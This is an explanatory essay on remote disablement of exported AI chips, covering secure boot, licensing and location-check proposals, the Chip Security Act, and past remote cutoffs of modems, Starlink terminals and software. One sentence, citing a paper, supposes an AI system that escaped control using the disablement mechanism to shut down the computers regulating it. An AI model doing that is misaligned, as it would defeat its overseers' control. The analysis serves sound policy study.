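# Remote disablement of AI chips as a weapon of war, and chip designs that prevent it

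## How an AI chip can be stopped from a distance

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. A few companies dominate the supply of these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of these companies are in the United States or countries allied with it. Other countries have to buy their chips, so they run important equipment whose manufacturer answers to a foreign government. That government is the seller state, and the country using the chips is the buyer state.

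Remote disablement means stopping or slowing an installed chip through a decision made elsewhere. Governments that want to enforce export controls, or some future treaty on AI, have an interest in it because it could stop chips that reach the wrong hands. But a government able to stop a smuggler's chips may also be able to stop a paying customer's, and a war would give it a reason to. How real that danger is depends a good deal on how the chips are disabled, so this section begins with what a chip needs to run.

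### What a chip needs in order to start

An accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, and the server's operating system needs a driver, which is software that passes work to the chip. The chip also contains small control processors that run firmware, low-level software that is stored on the chip or its board or loaded onto the chip at each start. Normally an owner can replace firmware only with an update that the manufacturer has signed.

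A file is digitally signed using a pair of matching numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for that particular file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, and changing even one character of the file makes the check fail. For the signature schemes in common use, there is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public key, at least on today's computers. A manufacturer can therefore give its public key to anyone, including rival governments, and remain the only party able to sign.

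With secure boot, the chip checks the signature on its firmware each time it starts and does not load firmware that fails. The check has to begin from something the owner cannot alter, called the root of trust, which is usually a key fixed in the silicon. A public key fixed in the chip lets it recognise the manufacturer's signature. The chip can also use a fixed secret key to prove which individual chip it is, because no other chip can produce the same signatures.

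Nvidia publishes little about how its own version works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for the H100, an older relative of the H200, by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents. Read-only code built into the chip first checks the firmware of a small security processor, which then starts. Some boards have a separate microcontroller that checks the same firmware a second time. The driver then supplies two more firmware files for the processor that manages the rest of the chip. The security processor verifies Nvidia's signature on the first file, which then runs and verifies the second. The managing processor starts only after both files are verified. Nvidia typically bundles these files with its driver releases, and it burns a unique identity key into each chip during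 manufacture.

*Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for a different line of accelerators, relies on the same two elements as Nvidia's chips: a key that the vendor embeds at the factory and a check of the vendor's signature at every boot.

So the manufacturer controls which firmware the chip will run. Even a buyer state with excellent programmers cannot write its own replacement unless it first breaks the protection. But in the startup sequence that Gu and colleagues describe, the chip does not need a message from Nvidia to start, because the driver, the firmware files and the keys for checking them are already on site. The exception they document is a confidential computing mode, in which the chip encrypts data so that the data center's operator cannot read it. Customers who use that mode run software that checks with an Nvidia service whether the chip's certificates are still valid. If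 they are not, the customer has a reason not to trust the chip with secrets, but the service's response does not instruct the chip to stop.

An ordinary H100 should therefore restart in an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection and relies on people to carry files in and out on physical drives. This setting is realistic because many leading AI developers are considering air gaps anyway to protect their models from theft, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

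### Commands, renewals and support

Someone elsewhere can stop an installed chip by sending it a command, by withholding a renewal it needs, or by withdrawing the support that keeps it in repair. These methods differ in speed and in what the owner can do about them, though people often call all three a "kill switch".

An active disable signal is a command that makes a working chip stop when it arrives. The chip must contain a mechanism that acts on the command, and the command needs a route to the chip, so an air gap blocks it. The sender can choose the day, and the signal can work as fast as the network carries it. The sender also has to know which chips to address, which is difficult when a smuggler has hidden them. Nvidia denies that its products contain such a mechanism. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, issued while American politicians were debating whether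 to require such controls, rejects them as a gift to hackers.

Another way to stop a chip is to withhold renewal of its operating license, a small, cryptographically signed digital file that lets the chip run for a set time or a set amount of computation. (An export license is different: it is a legal permission to sell.) The chip runs only while its operating license is valid, so it stops when the license runs out unless the issuer, whoever holds a key that signs these licenses, renews it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sketches a version in which a regulator periodically renews the license, the chip's producer handles the administration, and the chip stops or loses performance if the license expires.

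An air gap does not protect a chip that needs renewed licenses to keep running, because only the issuer can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a license can be delivered to an isolated chip on a physical drive, so renewal does not require an internet connection.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests making each license valid for days, for example, so that if something severs the link between chips and issuer, the operators have time to restore it or to bring in licenses by satellite or on storage devices. This helps if a cable breaks, but not if the issuer decides to stop issuing licenses, because there would be no new ones to deliver. The same paper mentions an even worse case, in which an attacker destroys every copy of the signing keys and the chips are permanently disabled. Buyers of licensed chips therefore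 depend on the issuer both to keep issuing licenses and to protect its keys.

These operating licenses are still mostly a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues say the research is at an early stage, but they point to a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses that unlock certain functions of a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of adding licenses to AI chips already in use through a firmware update, which secure boot would then protect. The owner would have to install the update, though, and might not if they expected the license to be used against them.

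The slowest way to stop a chip is to withdraw the manufacturer's support, meaning its updates, repairs and spare parts. The chips keep running on the firmware they have, but over the following months security holes and broken units go unfixed. American lawmakers are considering this kind of pressure on chipmaking equipment. A bill called the Match Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of such equipment destined for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, which carries a Reuters report.

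A missing firmware update can stop a chip just as a missing license would. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that can prove or enforce rules about the chip's use, a design called flexHEG. To keep these devices current, the paper suggests that the extra processor might block the chip unless firmware updates are installed regularly, say every three months, with the interval open to change. Anyone assessing such a chip should pay more attention to what happens when the updates stop than to what the contract calls them.

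### Why anyone wants this

Export controls are the most immediate motive. Since October 2022, American companies have typically needed a government license to sell advanced AI chips to China (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). But the license governs the sale, and chips can be moved afterwards. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume someone can verify who is using a chip after it is sold and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

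Ordinary enforcement can take years. NPR reports that the US Commerce Department began looking into possible chip diversion at Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore, in 2024, that a criminal investigation followed in 2025, and that the matter was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. If any chips were diverted, whoever received them had two years to use them.

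Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require neoclouds (newer cloud firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring tool. The tool is a light program on the customer's servers that helps operators show where their chips are, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language news report. The report adds that the tool is neither a built-in locator nor a remote switch. It may help to find a missing chip, but it will not disable one.

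Requiring chips to renew their licenses periodically may also deter theft, because a stolen chip is worth much less if the thief has to go back to the issuer for the next license. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a proposed Secure Chips Agreement between states: the authorities would switch off a signal to any diverted batch of chips, and the prospect of this would discourage diversion.

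Remote disablement might also benefit honest buyers. O'Gara and colleagues consider a US government that is tempted to extend its export controls to all third countries because it fears smuggling through them. If it could reliably locate chips and deactivate those that turned up in a forbidden country, it could let sales to the third countries continue. For a government in Southeast Asia, a chip that the US can disable may well be better than no chip.

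The most ambitious use is to verify and enforce a treaty on AI development. Petrie and colleagues note that major states are reluctant to restrain their own AI development without credible assurance that rivals will do the same. The proposed devices could verify, for instance, that nobody had trained a model with more than an agreed amount of computation, and could optionally block a training run that broke the limit. Petrie and colleagues want the devices to enforce limits as well as verify compliance because threats of punishment do not deter everyone. A terrorist group may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to resist it.

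Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and ranks hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature, estimating that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to reach enough chips. Sastry and colleagues thought remote enforcement might be justified only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high, partly because malicious actors, or an AI system that had escaped control, could use the mechanism to disable the computers it was meant to regulate. A seller state could do the same without breaking in, by ordering a company subject to its laws to disable them.

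### A blockade and a diverted shipment

It is easier to compare designs on a concrete case. The one below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

In this scenario, a buyer state lawfully runs 100,000 imported accelerators, roughly the scale at which a leading developer trains a large AI system, according to O'Gara and colleagues. On day 0, a naval blockade begins and the seller state stops cooperating. It provides no more licenses, updates or spare parts, and it is free to send any command that the chips will execute. Separately, someone diverted 1,000 chips of the same model to a prohibited user the day before.

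For any design, we can then ask how much lawful computing the buyer state loses through the seller's decision and how fast, and how long the diverted chips keep running.

The first question includes speed because there would be time to negotiate or find other chips if the loss began after two months, but not if it came in the first hour. The second question is needed because it would be easy to protect the buyer state by giving up on enforcement altogether. It is hard to satisfy both because the 1,000 chips and the 100,000 are physically alike. Any method that stops the diverted chips will stop both groups unless it depends on some difference between them.

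The baseline is a chip without licenses or switches, which is what Nvidia says it sells today. With such chips, the blockade has very little effect on the buyer state at first. O'Gara and colleagues assume an accelerator lasts around three years. If the fleet is evenly aged and nothing can be replaced, about 90 chips go out of service each day, or some 2,700 in the first month, less than 3% of the total. Even that is probably too high, since owners retire many chips that still work and a country under blockade would keep them. The forbidden user benefits equally from the lack of controls, because diverted chips that were new also run for about three years.

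## The dispute over switches in exported AI chips

Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, and no American law requires one. The bill closest to passing in Congress deals with locating chips, not disabling them. People still argue about it as though it required a kill switch, partly because earlier proposals would have let a license issuer disable a chip, and partly because one of the bill's sponsors wants to revive that idea.

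### From operating licenses to location checks

Two American think tanks brought the idea to Washington's attention in January 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, argued that the United States could permit exports of otherwise restricted chips if they had certain built-in protections. One was offline licensing, in which the chip checks a license that its owner has to keep renewing. The other, which the paper called a fixed set, would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of designated chips, so that a buyer couldn't join thousands of them into one big training cluster. Of the two, only licensing gives the seller state something to withhold after the sale.

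The same month, the Center for a New American Security published a similar proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They called for a secure module on each chip that could check for valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. They argued that this did not require secret monitoring or back doors.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied that foreign buyers would fear a unilateral shutdown by the United States. Even buyers who think a shutdown is unlikely may choose a competing chip if it is nearly as good and nobody abroad can shut it down.

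In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was planning a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking chips after their sale and for preventing them from booting without a proper license under export controls. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centers to protect them from theft.

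The Chip Security Act, the bill that Congress took up, included the tracking requirement but not the lock. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in the Senate on 8 May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced their version a week later. Foster became a co-sponsor.

### What the bill says about disabling chips

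Cotton's original text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" as any physical, software, firmware or hardware security measure, which is broad enough to include a kill switch. The immediate requirement was much narrower. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export.

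The second stage came closer to a switch. Commerce, working with the Defense Department, would have a year to study additional mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce would have to require any mechanism it judged appropriate within two more years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that such methods could include throttling (deliberately slowing a chip). So the 2025 text could have led to a form of remote disablement in about three years without another vote in Congress.

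Later versions moved away from this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In June Representative Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the effort in the House, offered a version for the annual defense bill. That version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern".

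Huizenga's definition keeps the broad wording but adds examples: periodic audits that count the chips at the approved site, a trusted company's attestation that all of them are accounted for, or a location check over a network. Commerce decides which mechanisms to require and can vary them by region or company. A chip could therefore comply without containing anything new.

The amendment states that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware.

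This is weaker than a ban, because Congress would only be saying that it isn't ordering a kill switch, and wouldn't be forbidding Commerce to ask for one. The same list of clauses doesn't change the department's other export-control enforcement powers. Commerce would also still study possible enhancements in a second stage, and could require those it finds appropriate. A future Secretary who wanted a kill switch could try to argue for one at that stage, although the clause on kill switches would make that argument awkward.

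The second stage has changed significantly, though. The study no longer has to cover modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, and Commerce "may" impose what it finds, where the 2025 text said "shall". The second stage is also slower. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that under the March committee text the first requirements could take a year and the enhanced ones about four. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips around before the auditors arrive.

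The amendment would reassure foreign buyers about kill switches, but less so on other points. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, while the bill's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. Governments that already suspect Washington of wanting control over their data centers will probably take less comfort than American lawmakers do in the difference between tracking chips and being able to disable them.

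### Why a location check does not stop a chip

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, says the bill doesn't call for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches, though opponents may claim it does. The way a network location check works supports the foundation's claim.

A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its own secret key and returns the result, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. In practice it is closer, because light is slower in fibre and the chip needs time to sign. Shanghai is more than 3,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai couldn't answer a landmark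 in Kuala Lumpur that fast. Whoever holds the chip can add delay to make it look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without extracting the key or moving the key to another device.

None of these steps gives the landmark control over the chip's work. If the chip fails to answer, the server can detect only the missing answer. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce's rule may require someone to report the failure after allowing a reasonable time to repair the mechanism, and the chip keeps computing in the meantime.

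In the blockade scenario, the buyer state could keep all 100,000 of its accelerators running if location checks were the only control. It could cut its outside connections and stop answering the checks, and the seller state would then be unable to locate the chips or slow them down. The 1,000 diverted chips would also keep running, as they would without any controls. The seller state might find out within days that they were missing, investigate the reseller and refuse it further shipments, which could prevent another diversion but would do very little about this one.

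Buyers still have two reasons to be uneasy. First, a register of chips and users would help anyone who later acquired a way to send disable signals. Second, a signed firmware update might add a command to stop the chip, just as it could add a location check. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let existing chips communicate with landmarks, because they already have the necessary hardware. The owner would have to install the update, however, and this risk exists with or without the Chip Security Act, since Nvidia already signs the firmware.

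### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The association was objecting to locating chips, not claiming that the bill would disable them.

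The claim that location verification is infeasible looks weak. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, points out that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia has called the software "technically feasible to develop". Chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so the center thinks adding location would take little technical change. AI Frontiers estimates that fewer than five hundred landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who doubts location verification would be much work for Nvidia.

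Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately made the same admission. When he discussed the bill's measures with them, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." The evidence is thin, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account, but the account is consistent with what the company had already conceded about software.

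The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer, because a few prototypes can't show how a system would behave across hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them behind firewalls or in air-gapped buildings that no landmark can reach. The trade associations want validation at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. Commerce could partly solve this by accepting inspections at sites where network checks don't work, although inspections cost more and have their own weaknesses. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the MIT Technology Review story, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that network checks were the cheapest of the bill's options.

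The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has a different objection, which is that location verification would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use these chips. Any extra code that answers outside messages does give attackers another place to look for flaws. How serious a flaw is depends on what the code can do. A flaw in a function that only signs random numbers might expose a chip's location or help someone fake it, while a flaw in a shutdown function could let an attacker stop the data center.

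The worry about losing customers is harder to dismiss. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the administration wants the world to rely on American AI infrastructure, and mandatory surveillance features could drive foreign governments away from it. This is the Center for Data Innovation's earlier argument applied to location verification, a milder mechanism. The bill's supporters reply that trackable chips would allow looser export rules, so some countries could buy more. Both effects could be real, and which is larger probably depends on how much a country trusts Washington and what other chips it can get.

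### China's accusation and Nvidia's denial

China reacted before any of these measures became law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the security risks and supply documents.

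Remote shutdown of an Nvidia chip is plausibly within technical reach. The chips have secret identity keys and run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia is well placed to build a shutdown function. But the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 already contains one, and none appears to have become public since. Proposals in Washington to add such a feature are, if anything, a reason to think it isn't there yet, although a buyer could reply that a secret switch wouldn't require legislation.

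Nvidia denied the charge within days and then set out its reasons in the statement on back doors, kill switches and spyware. It mainly argues that a built-in way to stop a chip is a security risk, because it creates a single point of failure and its designers can't guarantee that only the right people will use it. Nvidia's example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. The company also rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, because the owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it. It warns that hidden controls would damage trust in American technology.

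These are good arguments against a secret switch built permanently into the chip. They are weaker against an operating license that the buyer knows about and has agreed to, although keys could still be stolen. Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest in making these arguments. More importantly for a buyer state, a manufacturer's denial covers only its present products and intentions, and an outsider can't easily check either. A government that wanted more than Nvidia's word would have to look for undeclared switches itself.

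Chinese authorities then discouraged purchases. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. These steps fit a real fear of remote shutdown, but they would also make sense for a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The industrial motive is hard to rule out because the regulator's accusations had not been about the RTX Pro 6000D.

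China's response is therefore some evidence for the think tank's warning, but it is not conclusive. China is the main target of the controls, so it has more reason than most buyers to expect hostile use. Governments in the Gulf and Southeast Asia want American chips and have fewer alternatives of their own, so their reactions would be better evidence about ordinary customers.

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

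Since its denial, Nvidia has accepted considerably more tracking, but still not remote disablement. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, as a tool for customers, and told Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use the software, which will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says it will also check customers' sites after delivery.

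The software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report repeated in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A smuggler can leave it off. It could still help indirectly, because a customer that bought 1,000 chips and can show only 600 would have to account for the rest. In one example the newspaper gives, servers with advanced Nvidia chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

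There is no publicly documented case of Nvidia or any other manufacturer remotely disabling AI accelerators that a customer had deployed. The dispute is about a capability that someone might build or be hiding, and how a government would use it.

The Chip Security Act has come close to becoming law. By November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). People familiar with the talks told the journalist Maggie Eastland that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the final package. They said the bill had changed little.

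As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defense package and its negotiators had not released the final text. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of passing. Eastland describes the act as requiring a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, which is consistent with Huizenga's version. Foreign buyers will care whether the final text keeps the exact wording of the clause on kill switches.

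Foster doesn't think location is enough. In the November interview he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced chips to have licenses to operate and to verify them before connecting. His party takes control of the House on 3 January 2027, which should help him get a hearing. He also says more of his colleagues already support the Chip Security Act because of the Megaspeed scandal.

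A license check of this kind could disable the 1,000 diverted chips, which location checks cannot do, but it could also let the seller state disable the 100,000 lawful ones. Foster's brief public description does not specify how long a license would last or who would sign it, and those details largely determine how much harm a hostile issuer could do.

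## Equipment that has been disabled or cut off from a distance

Suppliers have already cut off other kinds of equipment remotely, in wars and in commercial disputes. These cases give some idea of how fast a cutoff can happen and how users recover. Some popular stories, such as the claim that a hidden switch blinded Syrian radar in 2007, are no help because nobody has confirmed them.

### An attack through the supplier's own network

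An intruder, not a supplier, caused the largest sudden shutdown among these cases. Viasat, an American company, provides satellite internet to households across Europe. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of its customers' modems went offline.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets people connect to an internal network from elsewhere. The intruder then reached the part of the network that operators use to manage the modems, and sent commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. They were what Viasat calls "legitimate" management commands, so the modems carried them out as if Viasat's own operators had sent them.

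The 2022 Viasat KA-SAT attack did most of its damage in about 45 minutes. It hit a majority of the active modems in Ukraine and many more in other countries. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists press reports in which a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" and American officials blamed the Russian military.

Recovery was much slower. The modems' electronics were undamaged and a factory reset could restore them, but many customers needed a new modem to get back online quickly. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March and was still supplying more.

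In the terms used for AI chips, the attack on Viasat's modems was an unauthorized active disable signal. It supports Nvidia's warning that a built-in switch is a gift to hackers. The comparison isn't perfect, because Viasat needed to manage its modems remotely, while an AI chip can work without a disable command.

### Starlink on both sides of a war

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has deliberately cut off users. Its Starlink terminals are useless without its satellites, so SpaceX can disable a terminal by refusing it service, without damaging it.

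Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink in 2022. Around 30 September that year, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region, Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal (2025). Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost contact, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later retook the town. One witness remembered the outage lasting several hours, and another several days.

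Reuters attributed this account to three people familiar with the order, who believed Musk was afraid of provoking a Russian nuclear strike. SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but didn't specify any errors. A better-known story, that Musk switched off Starlink in Crimea to stop an attack on Russian ships, is less reliable. Musk said that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to provide coverage there. His biographer Walter Isaacson, who first told the story, later conceded that his account was flawed.

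In February 2026, SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using in Ukraine. Starlink was never officially on sale in Russia, but the troops were using terminals imported through third countries and had begun attaching them to attack drones. Under an agreement between Ukraine and SpaceX, described in Kolomychenko (2026), *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, Ukrainian users registered their terminals with the government, and SpaceX disabled the unregistered ones operating in Ukraine. SpaceX also made terminals shut down above 90 kilometres per hour to make them useless on attack drones. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, dates the cut-off to 5 February.

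This is the nearest real case to licensing AI chips. The smuggled terminals were the same product as the lawful ones, and registration gave SpaceX a way to tell them apart. Registration also burdened lawful users, because any terminal stayed blocked until it was on the list. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* told people to allow up to 48 hours. Power cuts had overloaded the offices where civilians registered, queues formed early in the morning, and owners couldn't check whether their terminals were on the list.

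Losing Starlink seems to have hurt the Russian army. The Moscow Times (2026) describes infantry units that no longer knew what was happening on either side of them and drones that couldn't send data in real time. It also cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which found that Ukraine took more ground than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since 2023. American defense officials estimate that Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometres after the cut-off, according to Euromaidan Press' *Pentagon*.

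It is harder to say how much of this was due to Starlink, because on 10 February Russia's own internet censor began slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers relied on. The censor later agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed that its drone units were as effective as before, and blue News reports that this claim outraged pro-Russian war bloggers.

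Kolomychenko expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", because Russian troops still had radio and fibre-optic cable. That prediction looks about right, since the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Russia still had an overall advantage in March. Russian soldiers were trying to get back onto the network, including by recruiting Ukrainians to activate smuggled terminals.

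### Sanctions and a quarrel over sales

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost services from two foreign software companies after the European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025. Microsoft cut off Nayara employees' Outlook and Teams accounts, and Nayara turned to an Indian company for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", as quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

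Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored all its services just before the hearing, as ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025) reported on 30 July. The refinery cut production around this time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, rather than to Microsoft.

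SAP, a German maker of business software, held out much longer. Nayara already had SAP's software installed, so its problem was losing support. A Delhi High Court (2025) order lists what the refiner wanted back, including technical help and the keys it needed to install the software on new hardware. In 2026 Nayara was complaining of missing patches, downtime and a greater risk of software failures, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*. Nayara had an interest in making the harm sound serious, and Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025) had found the refiner's operations and sales recovering after two months, thanks to government support and workarounds.

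SAP's dispute with Nayara is close to what a buyer state might fear from a seller state. According to Bar and Bench, SAP's Indian subsidiary told the court that it couldn't provide the service without its German parent, and that its officials would be jailed in Germany if it broke the sanctions. Nayara's contract was under Indian law, but that law couldn't make engineers in Germany write patches. The court had not yet ruled on whether EU sanctions can override such a contract, according to Chambers' legal guide *Sanctions 2026*.

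In November 2024, some solar inverters, which turn the current from solar panels into the kind a house uses, stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message. It is less clear in this case whether someone disabled them remotely. Deye, the Chinese manufacturer that had supplied their hardware and software, told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown the message and that it hadn't controlled them remotely.

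A competitor, EG4 Electronics (2024), said that someone had disabled homeowners' inverters without authorization and that the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements. This suggests a dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own name, said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected owners discounted replacements. It also reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If that is true, a remote signal probably disabled the others, but nobody has established who sent it or how many inverters it reached.

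### Machines that lock when someone takes them

Japanese companies have long sold machine tools that stop working if the owner moves them. These machines can cut metal parts for weapons, so governments restrict their export. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007) reports that Mazak had begun fitting a relocation detector to every new machine, to prevent resale to countries and businesses barred from buying them. Once the detector trips, the machine won't restart until someone enters a unique password, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design. DMG MORI, another large manufacturer, also fits detectors to all its machines.

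With this lock, the owner needs a password from the manufacturer only after moving the machine. The manufacturer can keep a smuggled machine locked by refusing to supply the password, without having to find the machine or send it a command. It can't use the lock against a factory that leaves its machines where they are. That is a considerable advantage over a license that expires on a fixed date, which would give the issuer power over every machine.

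Locks on machine tools can also stop lawful owners from using their machines. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes someone who owned a Mori Seiki milling machine outright but needed an unlock code from the manufacturer to restart it after a move. Strong vibration can also trigger the lock, according to a warning notice in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024). In a war, a nearby explosion might therefore lock a lawful owner's machine when the owner could no longer get a code.

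Mazak's American president admitted in 2007 that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors, but manufacturers still fit them. This is some evidence against the argument that foreign buyers will abandon any product with such controls, but it isn't strong, because buyers who dislike the detectors have less choice when several large manufacturers fit them.

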